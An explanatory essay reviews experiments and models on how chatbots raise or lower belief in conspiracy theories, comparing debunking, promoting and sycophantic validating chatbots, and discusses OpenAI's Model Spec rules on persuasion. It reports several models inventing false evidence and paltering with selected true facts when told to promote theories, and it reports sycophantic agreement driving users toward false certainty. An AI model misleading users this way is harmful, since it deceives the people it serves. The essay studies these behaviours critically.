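The clause could change little about the debunking chatbot's arguments because it had seldom made things up. The researchers used an AI fact-checker to score the chatbot's checkable claims from 0 to 100, and counted those below 40 as false. When standard GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, 4.5% of its claims were false when it debunked and 22.8% when it promoted. Under the clause, the figures were 4.0% and 5.9%. The average accuracy of the promoting claims rose from 67.5 to 85.6, close to the 89.9 for debunking, so GPT-4o must have been able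 to tell, to some extent, which claims were false.

Promotion became weaker in two ways. In 14.8% of the promoting conversations, GPT-4o no longer made the case for the theory. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in the conversations where it did not comply. In the others, GPT-4o still argued for the theory, but its effect was only 64% of what standard GPT-4o had achieved without the clause.

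Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker promotion largely to the conversations in which the model switched sides, but their figures suggest a more even split. If GPT-4o had complied every time at 64% of its former strength, it would have raised belief by 7 to 8 points. By that estimate, weaker arguments account for about four of the seven points lost, and non-compliance for about three. This division is rough because the theories GPT-4o wouldn't promote were probably the ones with the fewest true facts in their favor.

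We can't tell whether GPT-4o would have become more accurate if the researchers had only removed the permission to invent evidence, because they changed two things at once. They also compared people from separately recruited samples. Participants' average age was 48 in the third experiment and 59 in the other two, although age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed. The researchers label the third experiment's results exploratory because they did not register it in advance.

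The remaining promoting effect came mostly from true statements. Using true statements to mislead is called paltering. A chatbot told to support the chemtrail theory could, for example, describe the CIA's MK Ultra experiments accurately and let the user conclude that the government is controlling behavior today.

Paltering also seems to account for much of GPT-4o's persuasive effect when it was free to lie. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, not far below the averages for all promoting conversations. The researchers did not randomly assign accuracy, so the theories in this group may have been easier to defend honestly. But judging a chatbot only by the share of its claims that are true would be a mistake, because GPT-4o could score well on that measure and still raise belief in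 something false.

### When a model ignores the instruction

The fourth experiment shows that other models don't all respond to a promoting instruction the way GPT-4o does. The researchers assigned 1,272 undecided people to one of four models, all among the strongest available at the time. The prompts again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote | Conversations in which it tried | Claims rated false | Change in belief |
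|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Whether Claude, Grok and Gemini raised or lowered belief depended on the instruction, as it had with GPT-4o. When told to debunk, the three models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and openly declined in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points as a result, so an operator using this prompt to spread a conspiracy theory would on average have weakened belief in it. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by a similar 14.6 points in *Just the Facts*, where it had the opposite instruction. The people in that trial were believers with much higher starting ratings, so the similarity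 may be partly a coincidence.

The prompts were the same, so the difference must lie in the models. OpenAI's training presumably made GPT-5.2 put accuracy ahead of this kind of instruction. The experiment can't show which part of the training did this, because the four models come from different companies and differ in almost every way.

Some people were also much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the model had complied, and estimated how much each person's belief would differ between the two instructions. The gap was 17.5 points for the quarter of people who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political identification made no reliable difference. The gap was about twice as large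 for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job as for theories about a cover-up at Area 51, a secret US military site.

Before and after the conversation, participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. After promotion by Claude or Grok, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, even though belief had risen by more than 20 points on a separate scale. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe. None of these posts went online, so actual sharing could differ.

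### Does the instruction explain the gap?

Several premises must hold for these experiments to show that debunkers and validators differ only because of their instructions, and the evidence for some of these premises is much better than for others.

The best-supported premise is that the instruction caused the opposite effects on belief. For GPT-4o, there is little room for another explanation, because the researchers assigned people at random, used the same model on both sides and reversed only which way the prompt told it to argue. Similar numbers of people also dropped out of each group.

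Four of the five models in these experiments followed the prompt, but GPT-5.2 mostly did not. An instruction can therefore be enough to reverse a chatbot's effect, depending on how the developer trained the model.

The argument also assumes that a default assistant behaves as if it had an instruction to promote, or at least not to debunk. These experiments can't test that because nobody discussed a theory with an uninstructed model, which was also the main gap in the 2024 trial. The 25 points between promoting and debunking show how far an instruction can move people, but not how much of the difference between real chatbots comes from instructions.

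Another problem is that promoting a theory is different from agreeing with a person. The promoting chatbot was told to persist, so it was supposed to keep arguing when the participant raised doubts. A chatbot that merely agreed would probably have accepted the doubts too. Participants had reasons on both sides, so it isn't obvious which side an agreeable chatbot would have taken.

An agreeable chatbot would make that choice more easily with a committed believer, but these experiments included none. Committed believers' ratings would have had little room to rise, and the harm might take another form, such as greater certainty or suspicion of more people. Costello and colleagues list the entrenchment of existing believers as a question for later research.

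### A conspiracy chatbot in public use

Some public chatbots spread conspiracy theories. *Uncensored AI* (Thomas and Schumann, 2026) cites a June 2026 report by the ratings company NewsGuard that a chatbot, also called Uncensored AI, had produced several false claims, including that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged, that Israeli agents killed Charlie Kirk and that Donald Trump staged attempts on his own life. American influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X shared screenshots of such answers as support for the theories. In the mock-post experiment, promotion hardly made ordinary people more willing to post, but a few people with large audiences can spread a chatbot's claims widely.

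Thomas and Schumann, of the broadcaster Euronews, also tested the chatbot. It usually answered with conspiracy theories and a lot of swearing. It denied the Holocaust and claimed that the European Union rigs elections in its member states. But it sometimes gave a more nuanced answer to a question that had produced a conspiracy theory on another attempt.

Popular chatbots usually behave differently. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all of them rejected the premise. However, the test used questions about recent news, not long conversations with a believer.

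There is no direct evidence that Uncensored AI was instructed to promote conspiracy theories. Thomas and Schumann's article includes neither the system prompt nor the name of the underlying model, and the company did not answer their request for comment. The company advertises "unfiltered information" on controversial topics. Its short entry in a business directory, P2PMarketData's *Uncensored AI*, lists "user-defined AI alignment" as an emphasis, which might mean that the chatbot adapts to what each user wants. Neither phrase amounts to an instruction to promote conspiracy theories.

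The answers themselves are a little more informative. One influencer asked, "Who do you think killed Charlie Kirk?", and the chatbot blamed Israeli intelligence. The Euronews journalists asked whether the Holocaust was real. Neither question contains a conspiracy theory for the chatbot to agree with, so agreement with the user is a poor explanation unless earlier messages had pushed the chatbot in that direction, which a screenshot can't rule out.

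A lack of safeguards doesn't fully explain why Uncensored AI favors conspiracy theories either, because the version of GPT-4o with its safeguards trained away argued against them as readily as for them, depending on its instruction. The other cause could be a system prompt that favors conspiracy theories, a prompt that only asks for shocking answers, or further training on conspiratorial text. Uncensored AI's occasional nuanced answers are slight evidence against a strict order to promote, since GPT-4o followed that order almost every time, but another model might follow it less consistently. Someone with access to the underlying model could test whether the company's system prompt is responsible by removing it and asking the same questions again.

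## Why agreeing with a believer is a different goal from promoting a belief

A chatbot instructed to promote a particular theory tries to increase the user's belief in it, whatever the user says. A validator instead agrees with whatever the user last said, so the user decides which view it supports and can change that view with the next message.

Suppose a believer, a skeptic and an undecided person each talk to the promoter and the validator about the claim that the moon landing was faked. The believer says that the shadows in the photographs look wrong. Both chatbots offer more evidence of a hoax, and the validator may also praise the believer for noticing. Their replies may be almost identical.

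The skeptic points out that the Apollo astronauts brought back hundreds of kilograms of rock. The promoter has to explain the rocks away. The validator agrees that the rocks prove the landings happened and adds another reason to trust the official account, so it sounds like a debunker.

Suppose an undecided person finds the shadows in the Moon landing photos odd but the Moon rocks convincing. A chatbot promoting the hoax theory would use the shadows as evidence and dispute the rocks. A chatbot validating the person would agree with whichever point they emphasized, and would switch sides if their emphasis changed in the next message.

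A test that uses only believers can't distinguish a promoter from a validator, because both will agree with the user. A better test is to ask the chatbot the same question twice, stating opposite opinions. A promoter will support the same belief both times, while a validator will agree with whichever opinion it's given.

Average belief change can also miss a validator's effect. Costello and colleagues tested their promoting chatbot on undecided people and measured the average change in belief. A validator talking to the same people might have raised belief by 10 points among those who leaned toward the theory and lowered it by 10 among those who leaned away. The average change would then be about zero, although everyone had become more extreme. To detect this effect, researchers have to check whether people move further in the direction they already leaned.

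### A model of a chatbot that only agrees

Can agreement alone lead someone to a false belief, if the chatbot isn't trying to persuade them of anything? Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied this with a mathematical model. Their simulated user is perfectly rational and revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The model has six main quantities:

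- *H* is the fact in question, which is either 1 or 0. In their example, *H* = 1 means that vaccines are safe, which is true, and *H* = 0 means that they are dangerous.
- *p*(*H*) is the user's current belief, expressed as a probability.
- *H*\* is the hypothesis that the user voices in a given round. The model draws it at random according to the user's belief, so someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in about 70% of rounds.
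- *D* stands for the facts that the chatbot could mention, such as the day's headlines. There are two per round in the simulations. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
- ρ (rho) is the chatbot's reply, which reports one of these facts, truthfully or not.
- π (pi) is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. It has nothing to do with circles.

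In each round, the user voices *H*\* and the chatbot privately draws its two facts. With probability 1 − π, it picks one at random and reports it honestly. With probability π, it sends whichever reply would most increase the user's belief in *H*\*, even if it has to make the fact up. The user then multiplies the old belief in each hypothesis by the probability of getting that reply if the hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

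*p*(*H* | ρ) ∝ *p*(ρ | *H*) × *p*(*H*)

A "naive" user assumes that every reply is honest. Each reply that supports the user's voiced hypothesis therefore multiplies their odds that it is true by 1.5, because a supporting fact appears with probability 3/5 if the hypothesis is true and 2/5 if it is false. The table shows an undecided user who voices the same suspicion five times and gets agreement every time.

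| Agreeing replies so far | Odds for the suspicion | Belief |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 : 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 9 : 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 : 8 | 77% |
| 4 | 81 : 16 | 84% |
| 5 | 243 : 32 | 88% |

Seven more agreeing replies would take the user past 99%. The chatbot could have invented all twelve facts, and the user's only error of reasoning would have been trusting the source.

In the full model, the user doesn't voice the same view every time. When the user's belief is at 60%, the next message has a 40% chance of expressing the opposite view, and an agreeable chatbot would then bring the belief back to 50%. But as belief rises, the user voices the other view less often and gets less evidence for it. This feedback produces the spiral. The chatbot looks only one reply ahead and doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true. Chandra and colleagues stress that it has no goal of convincing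 the user of either answer.

Under the same assumptions, the next table compares the two goals for the three people in the moon landing example. It gives the share of naive users who would end up at least 99% sure that a theory is true if the validator agreed with every message (π = 1) and the promoter always sent a reply that supported the theory.

| Starting belief in the theory | With the validator | With the promoter |
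|---|---:|---:|
| Believer, 77% | 97% | 100% |
| Undecided, 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Skeptic, 23% | 3% | 100% |

Users whom the validator does not convince of the theory become just as sure that it is false. Which chatbot a user talks to matters a great deal for skeptics but hardly at all for believers.

Real people are much harder to move than this. Even when GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, undecided people ended up far from certain on average. People know things the chatbot hasn't told them, and they don't treat every reply as a new and independent fact.

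Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. All users started undecided, and the researchers counted how many ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached one half when every reply was. For comparison, the researchers cite an estimate that 50% to 70% of replies from leading models are sycophantic, though they treat it as a rough guide.

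To separate the effects of agreement and falsehood, they also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's view. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every level. They then restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true facts but let it choose which ones to present. It still caused spirals, though fewer than before, so a validator, like a promoter, can mislead people with true statements.

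A debunker doesn't need this kind of feedback. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues replaced the dialogue with a single message tailored to the person's belief, and the message still lowered belief. By contrast, a single agreeing reply has a limited effect in the model, because most of the harm comes from how each reply changes what the user says next.

### Why knowing about flattery doesn't fully protect the user

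Users who know that a chatbot may be flattering them should give its agreement less weight. Chandra and colleagues therefore modeled an "informed" user who understands the chatbot's strategy but not how often it flatters (π). This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and works out both π and *H* from the replies.

The informed user was much safer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, they became rarer because such constant agreement is easy to notice.

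Moderate flattery can mislead even a user who knows how common it is. Suppose the user knows that exactly half of the replies are flattery. If the user's suspicion is correct, the chance of an agreeing reply is 80%, because all of the flattering replies and three-fifths of the honest ones agree. If the suspicion is wrong, the chance is 70%. An agreeing reply is therefore still evidence for the suspicion, at odds of 8 to 7. Five agreeing replies raise the user's belief from 50% to 66%, compared with 88% for the naive user, who treats every reply as honest. Ignoring the replies would be a mistake, since half of them are honest, but if the user gives them any weight, a run of agreeing replies can strengthen a false suspicion.

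Selected true facts were more dangerous to the informed user than invented ones, probably because they leave fewer signs of flattery. It is easier for a user to become suspicious of a chatbot that always agrees than of one that reports real headlines, some of them unwelcome.

The remaining risk is small for an ideal reasoner. A well-calibrated person who is 99% sure is wrong about one time in a hundred. So if the user's expectations about flattery are right on average, these spirals can occur in only about 1% of conversations. Chandra and colleagues answer that even a very low rate would affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

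Warnings seem to help real people less than knowledge helps the ideal user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and considered it less objective than people who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

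The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt. It also concerned people's judgments of their own behavior, which may be harder to correct than a belief about the moon. Still, this chatbot was instructed to take the user's side throughout, and the ideal informed user would have easily detected that much flattery.

The simulations leave out much of what happens in real conversations. Users can't look anything up, and each round brings new facts. The researchers chose the numerical settings arbitrarily, although they report that the overall pattern doesn't depend strongly on them. Later work has extended the approach. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a system with two stable beliefs, one of them delusional. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that influence in both directions fit real chat logs better than influence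 in only one.

### Searching for a hidden rule

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tested a similar idea on people. Their theory assumes a slightly milder chatbot, which draws its examples at random from those that would occur if the user's hypothesis were true. They prove that talking to this chatbot does not change the average belief of many rational users, because the examples contain no information about the world. But each user becomes more confident in whichever hypothesis they voiced.

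Their number-rule experiment used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The 557 participants started with the numbers 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1.

If someone guessed "numbers that increase by two", a confirming chatbot might reply with 8-10-12. That sequence fits both the guess and the true rule, so the person learns nothing about which is correct. A disconfirming chatbot might reply with 2-8-14, which fits the rule but not the guess. In another group, the chatbot used a prepared list of random even numbers and ignored the guess. The default chatbot had instructions to run the task but none about how to choose sequences.

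| Sequences from the chatbot | People who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used either the default chatbot or the confirming one became a little more confident, and very few found the rule. Those who saw random sequences lost most of their confidence, which was appropriate because most of them were still wrong.

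None of the chatbots was promoting a particular rule. One person could leave more confident that the numbers had to increase by two, and another more confident in a different wrong answer. The confirming chatbot told no lies, because all of its sequences followed the true rule, so it was a real example of the sycophant that selects among true facts.

A fifth chatbot was told to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but was given no instructions about the sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate with the default chatbot. Batista and Griffiths don't report a direct test of this difference, so it may be due to chance. Still, the result doesn't suggest that praise does more damage than the choice of evidence.

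The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. The confirming and disconfirming groups differed clearly in confidence, but the difference in how many found the rule was not statistically significant. The researchers' test of whether the default and confirming chatbots were equivalent allowed for a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points in discovery, a wide margin when the rates are 5.9% and 8.4%. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of people in the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group.

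The puzzle also gives a chatbot unusual control over the evidence. Participants could learn about the rule only from the sequences they received, whereas someone who suspects a government cover-up has usually read about it elsewhere. People are also unlikely to care deeply about a number rule. Batista and Griffiths note that stronger beliefs could be harder to shift, but that developers may also have trained models to be especially careful not to offend people on subjects they feel strongly about.

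### Chatbots that validate, challenge or have no instruction

Political opinions are closer to the beliefs that people bring to a chatbot. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 Americans, which they report in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. People rated their attitude to a political issue and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with a chatbot, and rated both again. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the four groups in the first experiment, in which people talked to GPT-4o:

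- The validating chatbot had an instruction to affirm the person's view of gun control.
- The disagreeable chatbot had an instruction to question that view and open the person up to others.
- The unprompted chatbot discussed gun control without any prior instruction.
- The control chatbot talked about owning cats and dogs.

The second experiment repeated this design with GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third dropped the unprompted chatbot and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

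The validating instruction worked much as the mathematical models would predict, but the effect was small. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that attitudes became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and certainty rose by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These figures aren't comparable with the double-digit changes in the conspiracy trials, because extremity is the distance from the middle of a scale, while those trials measured movement toward or away from a particular claim.

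In the third experiment, the researchers separated facts from validation. Some of the validating and disagreeable chatbots gave facts about the issue, while others only affirmed or challenged the person. Attitudes ended up more extreme with the validating chatbot than with the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

Facts seem to account for most of a validator's effect on people's opinions, as they do for a debunker's. But a debunker looks for facts that count against the theory, while a validator looks for facts that suit the user. A pleasant tone had little direct effect on opinions here, though it may keep people talking, which could matter a great deal over many conversations.

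People also consistently chose to interact with validating chatbots over disagreeable ones, and they saw the validating ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. After talking to a validator, they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. If people choose their own chatbot, those who would benefit most from being challenged may avoid chatbots that disagree with them.

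### What the unprompted chatbot did

The unprompted chatbot is the closest to a default assistant in these controlled trials. Rathje and colleagues predicted that it would make attitudes more extreme, but Iyer reports no significant increase. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, likewise say the experiments found no effect of standard models on political attitudes.

This counts against the idea that a default assistant acts as a validator even without the written instruction, but it doesn't establish that the effect is zero. The first experiment had 1,083 participants, or about 270 per group if the groups were similar in size. Since even a chatbot explicitly told to validate moved extremity by less than three points, an effect half as large would have been easy to miss. The conversations were also brief, which gave any feedback little time to build up.

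The result also seems to conflict with the number puzzle, where the default chatbot closely resembled the confirming one. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment suggests how both results could be right. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest or to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes to one of two chatbots. One had a prompt that imitated ChatGPT's usual style, and the other had an extra instruction to make people feel confident in their leaning.

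On average, 62% of the considerations the ChatGPT-like chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, and it was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. Judged by whether its answer shifts when the same question comes with the opposite opinion, it was a mild validator. Yet it moved people's choices away from their leanings. Compared with deciding alone, using the chatbot narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% expected it to widen the gap.

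Conlon and Schwardmann think the other 38% of considerations explain this. People have usually already thought of the reasons for their own view, so a reason against it is more likely to be new to them. This fits the difference between the experiments. In the number puzzle, a confirming sequence contained nothing that could challenge the person's guess, but in an ordinary conversation, even a flattering chatbot may mention a reason against the person's view.

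With the extra instruction, supporting considerations rose to 77% and the moderating effect nearly disappeared. So sycophancy did affect people, but even this chatbot did not make their choices significantly more extreme than deciding alone did. They also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ChatGPT-like version. This doesn't contradict the preference found by Rathje and colleagues, whose participants compared a validator with a chatbot that challenged them. People seem to prefer agreement to opposition, but they don't seem to want as much agreement as possible.

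A default assistant can also lean toward one side. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 participants in which people in the United Kingdom talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. In two groups, the researchers assigned the model a position to maintain, without telling it to persuade anyone, and opinions moved toward that position. In another group, they assigned it no position, and opinions moved in the pro-feminist direction. A pure validator would have agreed with each person's own view, so even without an assigned position, GPT-4o behaved a little like a promoter.

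GPT-4o also flattered and accommodated people in nearly every conversation. Frantzi and colleagues found no link between this sycophancy and opinion change, but the evidence is weak because there were few conversations without it for comparison. Like the DebunkBot's friendly openings, GPT-4o's agreeable manner did not reliably indicate which view its arguments would support.

These topics differ from conspiracy theories because views on issues like gun control or feminism depend partly on values. A more extreme opinion on them isn't necessarily less accurate, and a chatbot has good reason to present more than one side. Whether astronauts landed on the moon is a question of fact, and the evidence strongly favors one side, which might make a default assistant more willing to disagree with the user. But people have usually heard both sides of the gun control debate many times, while someone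 with a new suspicion about an obscure event may know only what the chatbot and a few websites have told them. The small changes in political attitudes may therefore understate how much a chatbot's agreement can affect such a person.

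## What developers tell ordinary assistants to do about false beliefs

A default assistant has no instruction about the particular theory a user brings up, but its developer has written general rules for handling false claims. OpenAI's rules are the most useful to compare with the debunking instruction because most of the belief-change trials used OpenAI's models. The company publishes these rules in its *Model Spec*, and the October 27, 2025 version covers disagreement, flattery, objectivity and persuasion, with short sample conversations showing good and bad replies.

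The rules affect the model mainly through training, although they read like a very long system prompt. If they make ChatGPT hold back from arguing with a believer, they do so because of that training. When OpenAI released the first draft, *Model Spec* (2024), it planned to use the text as guidance for the researchers and data labelers who produce training examples. It was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly.

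Anthropic likewise trains Claude on a written constitution. According to *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models follow such documents, the traits Anthropic wants in Claude include "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness". Traits alone don't settle how to answer someone who believes the moon landing was faked, because an open-minded assistant might examine the believer's evidence or just not object to it. OpenAI's sample conversations are easier to compare with a debunking prompt, but they are evidence of what the company intends, and *SpecEval* warns of significant gaps between such documents and how models behave.

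### How OpenAI changed its rule on persuasion

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists the ten default behaviors in the 2024 draft. One was "Don't try to change anyone's mind", and none was about flattery. OpenAI wanted the assistant to "inform, not influence" and to make users feel heard. It expected this to conflict with the facts sometimes, and in those cases the assistant was still supposed to present the facts while acknowledging that users can believe whatever they want.

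In OpenAI's example, a user asks, "So you know how the Earth is flat?" The recommended reply acknowledges that some people believe this but says scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere. The rejected reply opens with an apology and a refusal to endorse the claim. Both replies contradict the user, so OpenAI apparently objected to the lecturing tone of the second. If the user insists, OpenAI recommends replying that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the assistant is "not here to persuade you".

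In February 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec with a section called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents this section as part of a commitment to intellectual freedom. In the October 2025 text, the section includes rules against sycophancy and against steering users toward the assistant's own agenda. It also has a guideline for conversations that seem to conflict with the user's long-term goals, which the assistant should assume include learning and truth-seeking. The assistant may therefore gently correct factual errors, but it should never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative".

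OpenAI kept the flat-earth conversation but changed what follows the assistant's first reply. In one continuation, the user points out that the horizon looks flat. The assistant agrees that it does, explains that the Earth is too large for its curve to be visible from the ground, and adds that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. In the other, the user just insists that the Earth is flat, and the assistant answers, "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!"

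In the 2025 example, the assistant still says it isn't trying to persuade the user. But unlike in the 2024 example, it doesn't treat the shape of the Earth as a matter of personal belief or let an insistent user have the last word on the facts.

However, an appeal to consensus is a weak argument for many conspiracy believers because they distrust the institutions behind the consensus. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own reading of transcripts from the 2024 debunking trial, in which one participant told the chatbot that they were "not as quick to trust official government sources". Someone like that needs evidence they can check for themselves, such as the ship's hull, but under the 2025 rules they get it only if they show some interest in the facts.

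According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", so the October 2025 wording on this point may no longer apply exactly.

### Informing, correcting and persuading

An assistant can pursue four goals when a false belief comes up. The goals differ in what prompts them and what counts as success.

| Goal | What prompts it | What counts as success | OpenAI's rule, October 2025 |
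|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | The user asks what a theory claims | The user has an accurate account | Cover the main views in proportion to their support |
| Correcting when asked | The user asks whether the theory is true | The user has a clear answer | Follow the evidence, whatever the user hopes to hear |
| Correcting unasked | The user states a falsehood while asking for something else | The user knows that the claim is wrong, and why | Correct briefly and gently, then respect the user's decision |
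| Persuading | Someone wants the user's mind changed | The user believes the theory less | Generally fine on request, never on the assistant's own initiative |

The debunking instruction sets the goal in the last row. An assistant whose only goal is to correct an error can stop once it has laid out the facts, even if the user is unconvinced. One whose goal is to persuade has a reason to keep going and to leave out true facts that might help the other side. OpenAI classes selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as forms of steering.

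Whether persuasion is acceptable depends on who asked for it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," and the assistant should argue for taxes. OpenAI marks the reply "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" as a violation, although the 2024 draft recommended almost the same words for the insistent flat-earther.

Correcting and persuading can look alike. When the user mentions the flat horizon, the assistant answers that specific reason for doubt, as the debunking prompt also instructs. Believers in the 2024 trial opened with their reasons, so a default assistant following these rules could have given them much of the same counterevidence. The facts-only chatbot in *Just the Facts* lowered belief without otherwise trying to persuade. The two kinds of assistant differ more in how long they keep going. The debunking chatbot argued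 for three rounds, often with hundreds of words per reply, while the default assistant gives the insistent flat-earther one sentence.

The sycophancy rule addresses most of the difference between a validator and an accurate assistant. When a question has a factual answer, the facts in the reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant may empathize with a user's reasons for a view but should not change its position just to agree. Testing a chatbot by asking it the same question twice, with opposite opinions attached, applies the same standard.

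This rule applies to questions, but believers also make requests. Someone who wants help with a blog post about how the moon landing was faked hasn't asked whether it was. An assistant could write the post without changing its position, because it never stated one. OpenAI's honesty rule partly addresses this. It treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a kind of lying, so the assistant should at least mention that the landing happened.

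### Who can change the rules

OpenAI lets users and operators override many of these defaults. In one example, a frustrated user writes, "I don't want to hear about both sides!" and the assistant agrees to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. When someone with a false belief makes this request, it is in effect a mild instruction to validate that belief. The honesty rule still applies unless someone explicitly overrides it too, but even true facts can mislead if the assistant selects only those that support one side.

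Operators have even more freedom. In OpenAI's example, an operator tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it does, although the user may not know about the instruction. The debunking prompt is the same type of override. Under the written rules, so is a prompt to promote a conspiracy theory, although OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly argued against them, which was stricter than these rules required. Other rules, or other parts of its training, may explain why.

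OpenAI has accepted a tighter limit for its own app, ChatGPT. It has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the app's objectivity, and it repeated that promise in its 2026 explanation of the Model Spec. If the company keeps this promise, a hidden instruction to validate conspiracy theories can't be the reason that ChatGPT sometimes encourages them.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule on delusions that neither operators nor users can override. The assistant should acknowledge the user's feelings without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief that might cause distress. If a user calmly reports that newscasters can read their thoughts, OpenAI recommends mentioning coincidence and asking whether the newscasters ever fail to mention what the user is thinking. This question resembles street epistemology because it invites the user to find the counterevidence.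 If the user is frightened, the assistant should suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

This rule applies less clearly to conspiracy theories. Believing that the moon landing was faked rarely distresses anyone, but believing that the government sprays chemicals over one's house might. The assistant often can't tell from a few messages how much a belief is affecting someone's life.

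### Should an assistant try to change minds unasked?

The case for unasked persuasion starts with the harm false beliefs can cause. Someone who believes vaccines are part of a plot may leave a child unvaccinated, and the people with the firmest beliefs are unlikely to seek out a debunking chatbot. If they ever hear a good rebuttal from an AI, it will probably be while they are using an assistant for something else.

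The other main argument is that persuasion with evidence respects people's ability to reason. A user can check a fact about steel or moon rocks and reject the conclusion. The trials by Costello and colleagues support the idea that such facts can persuade believers, but the researchers need not think ChatGPT should start arguments on its own, since their participants had signed up for a study.

OpenAI takes the opposite position in its written rules. It regards forming opinions as a core part of autonomy and identity, and writes that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". In the 2026 explanation, OpenAI argues that it would be "adjudicating morality" if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. The argument is stronger for euthanasia than for the moon landing, where a developer can appeal to evidence without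 imposing its values.

A defender of persuasion can answer that staying quiet influences people too. OpenAI considers refusing to discuss a polarizing topic a form of agenda. By similar reasoning, an assistant that helps someone look for the people behind a nonexistent plot has already taken a side. This is a good reason to correct the user, but not to keep persuading after the user has seen the evidence and wants to move on, because the assistant is then no longer hiding anything.

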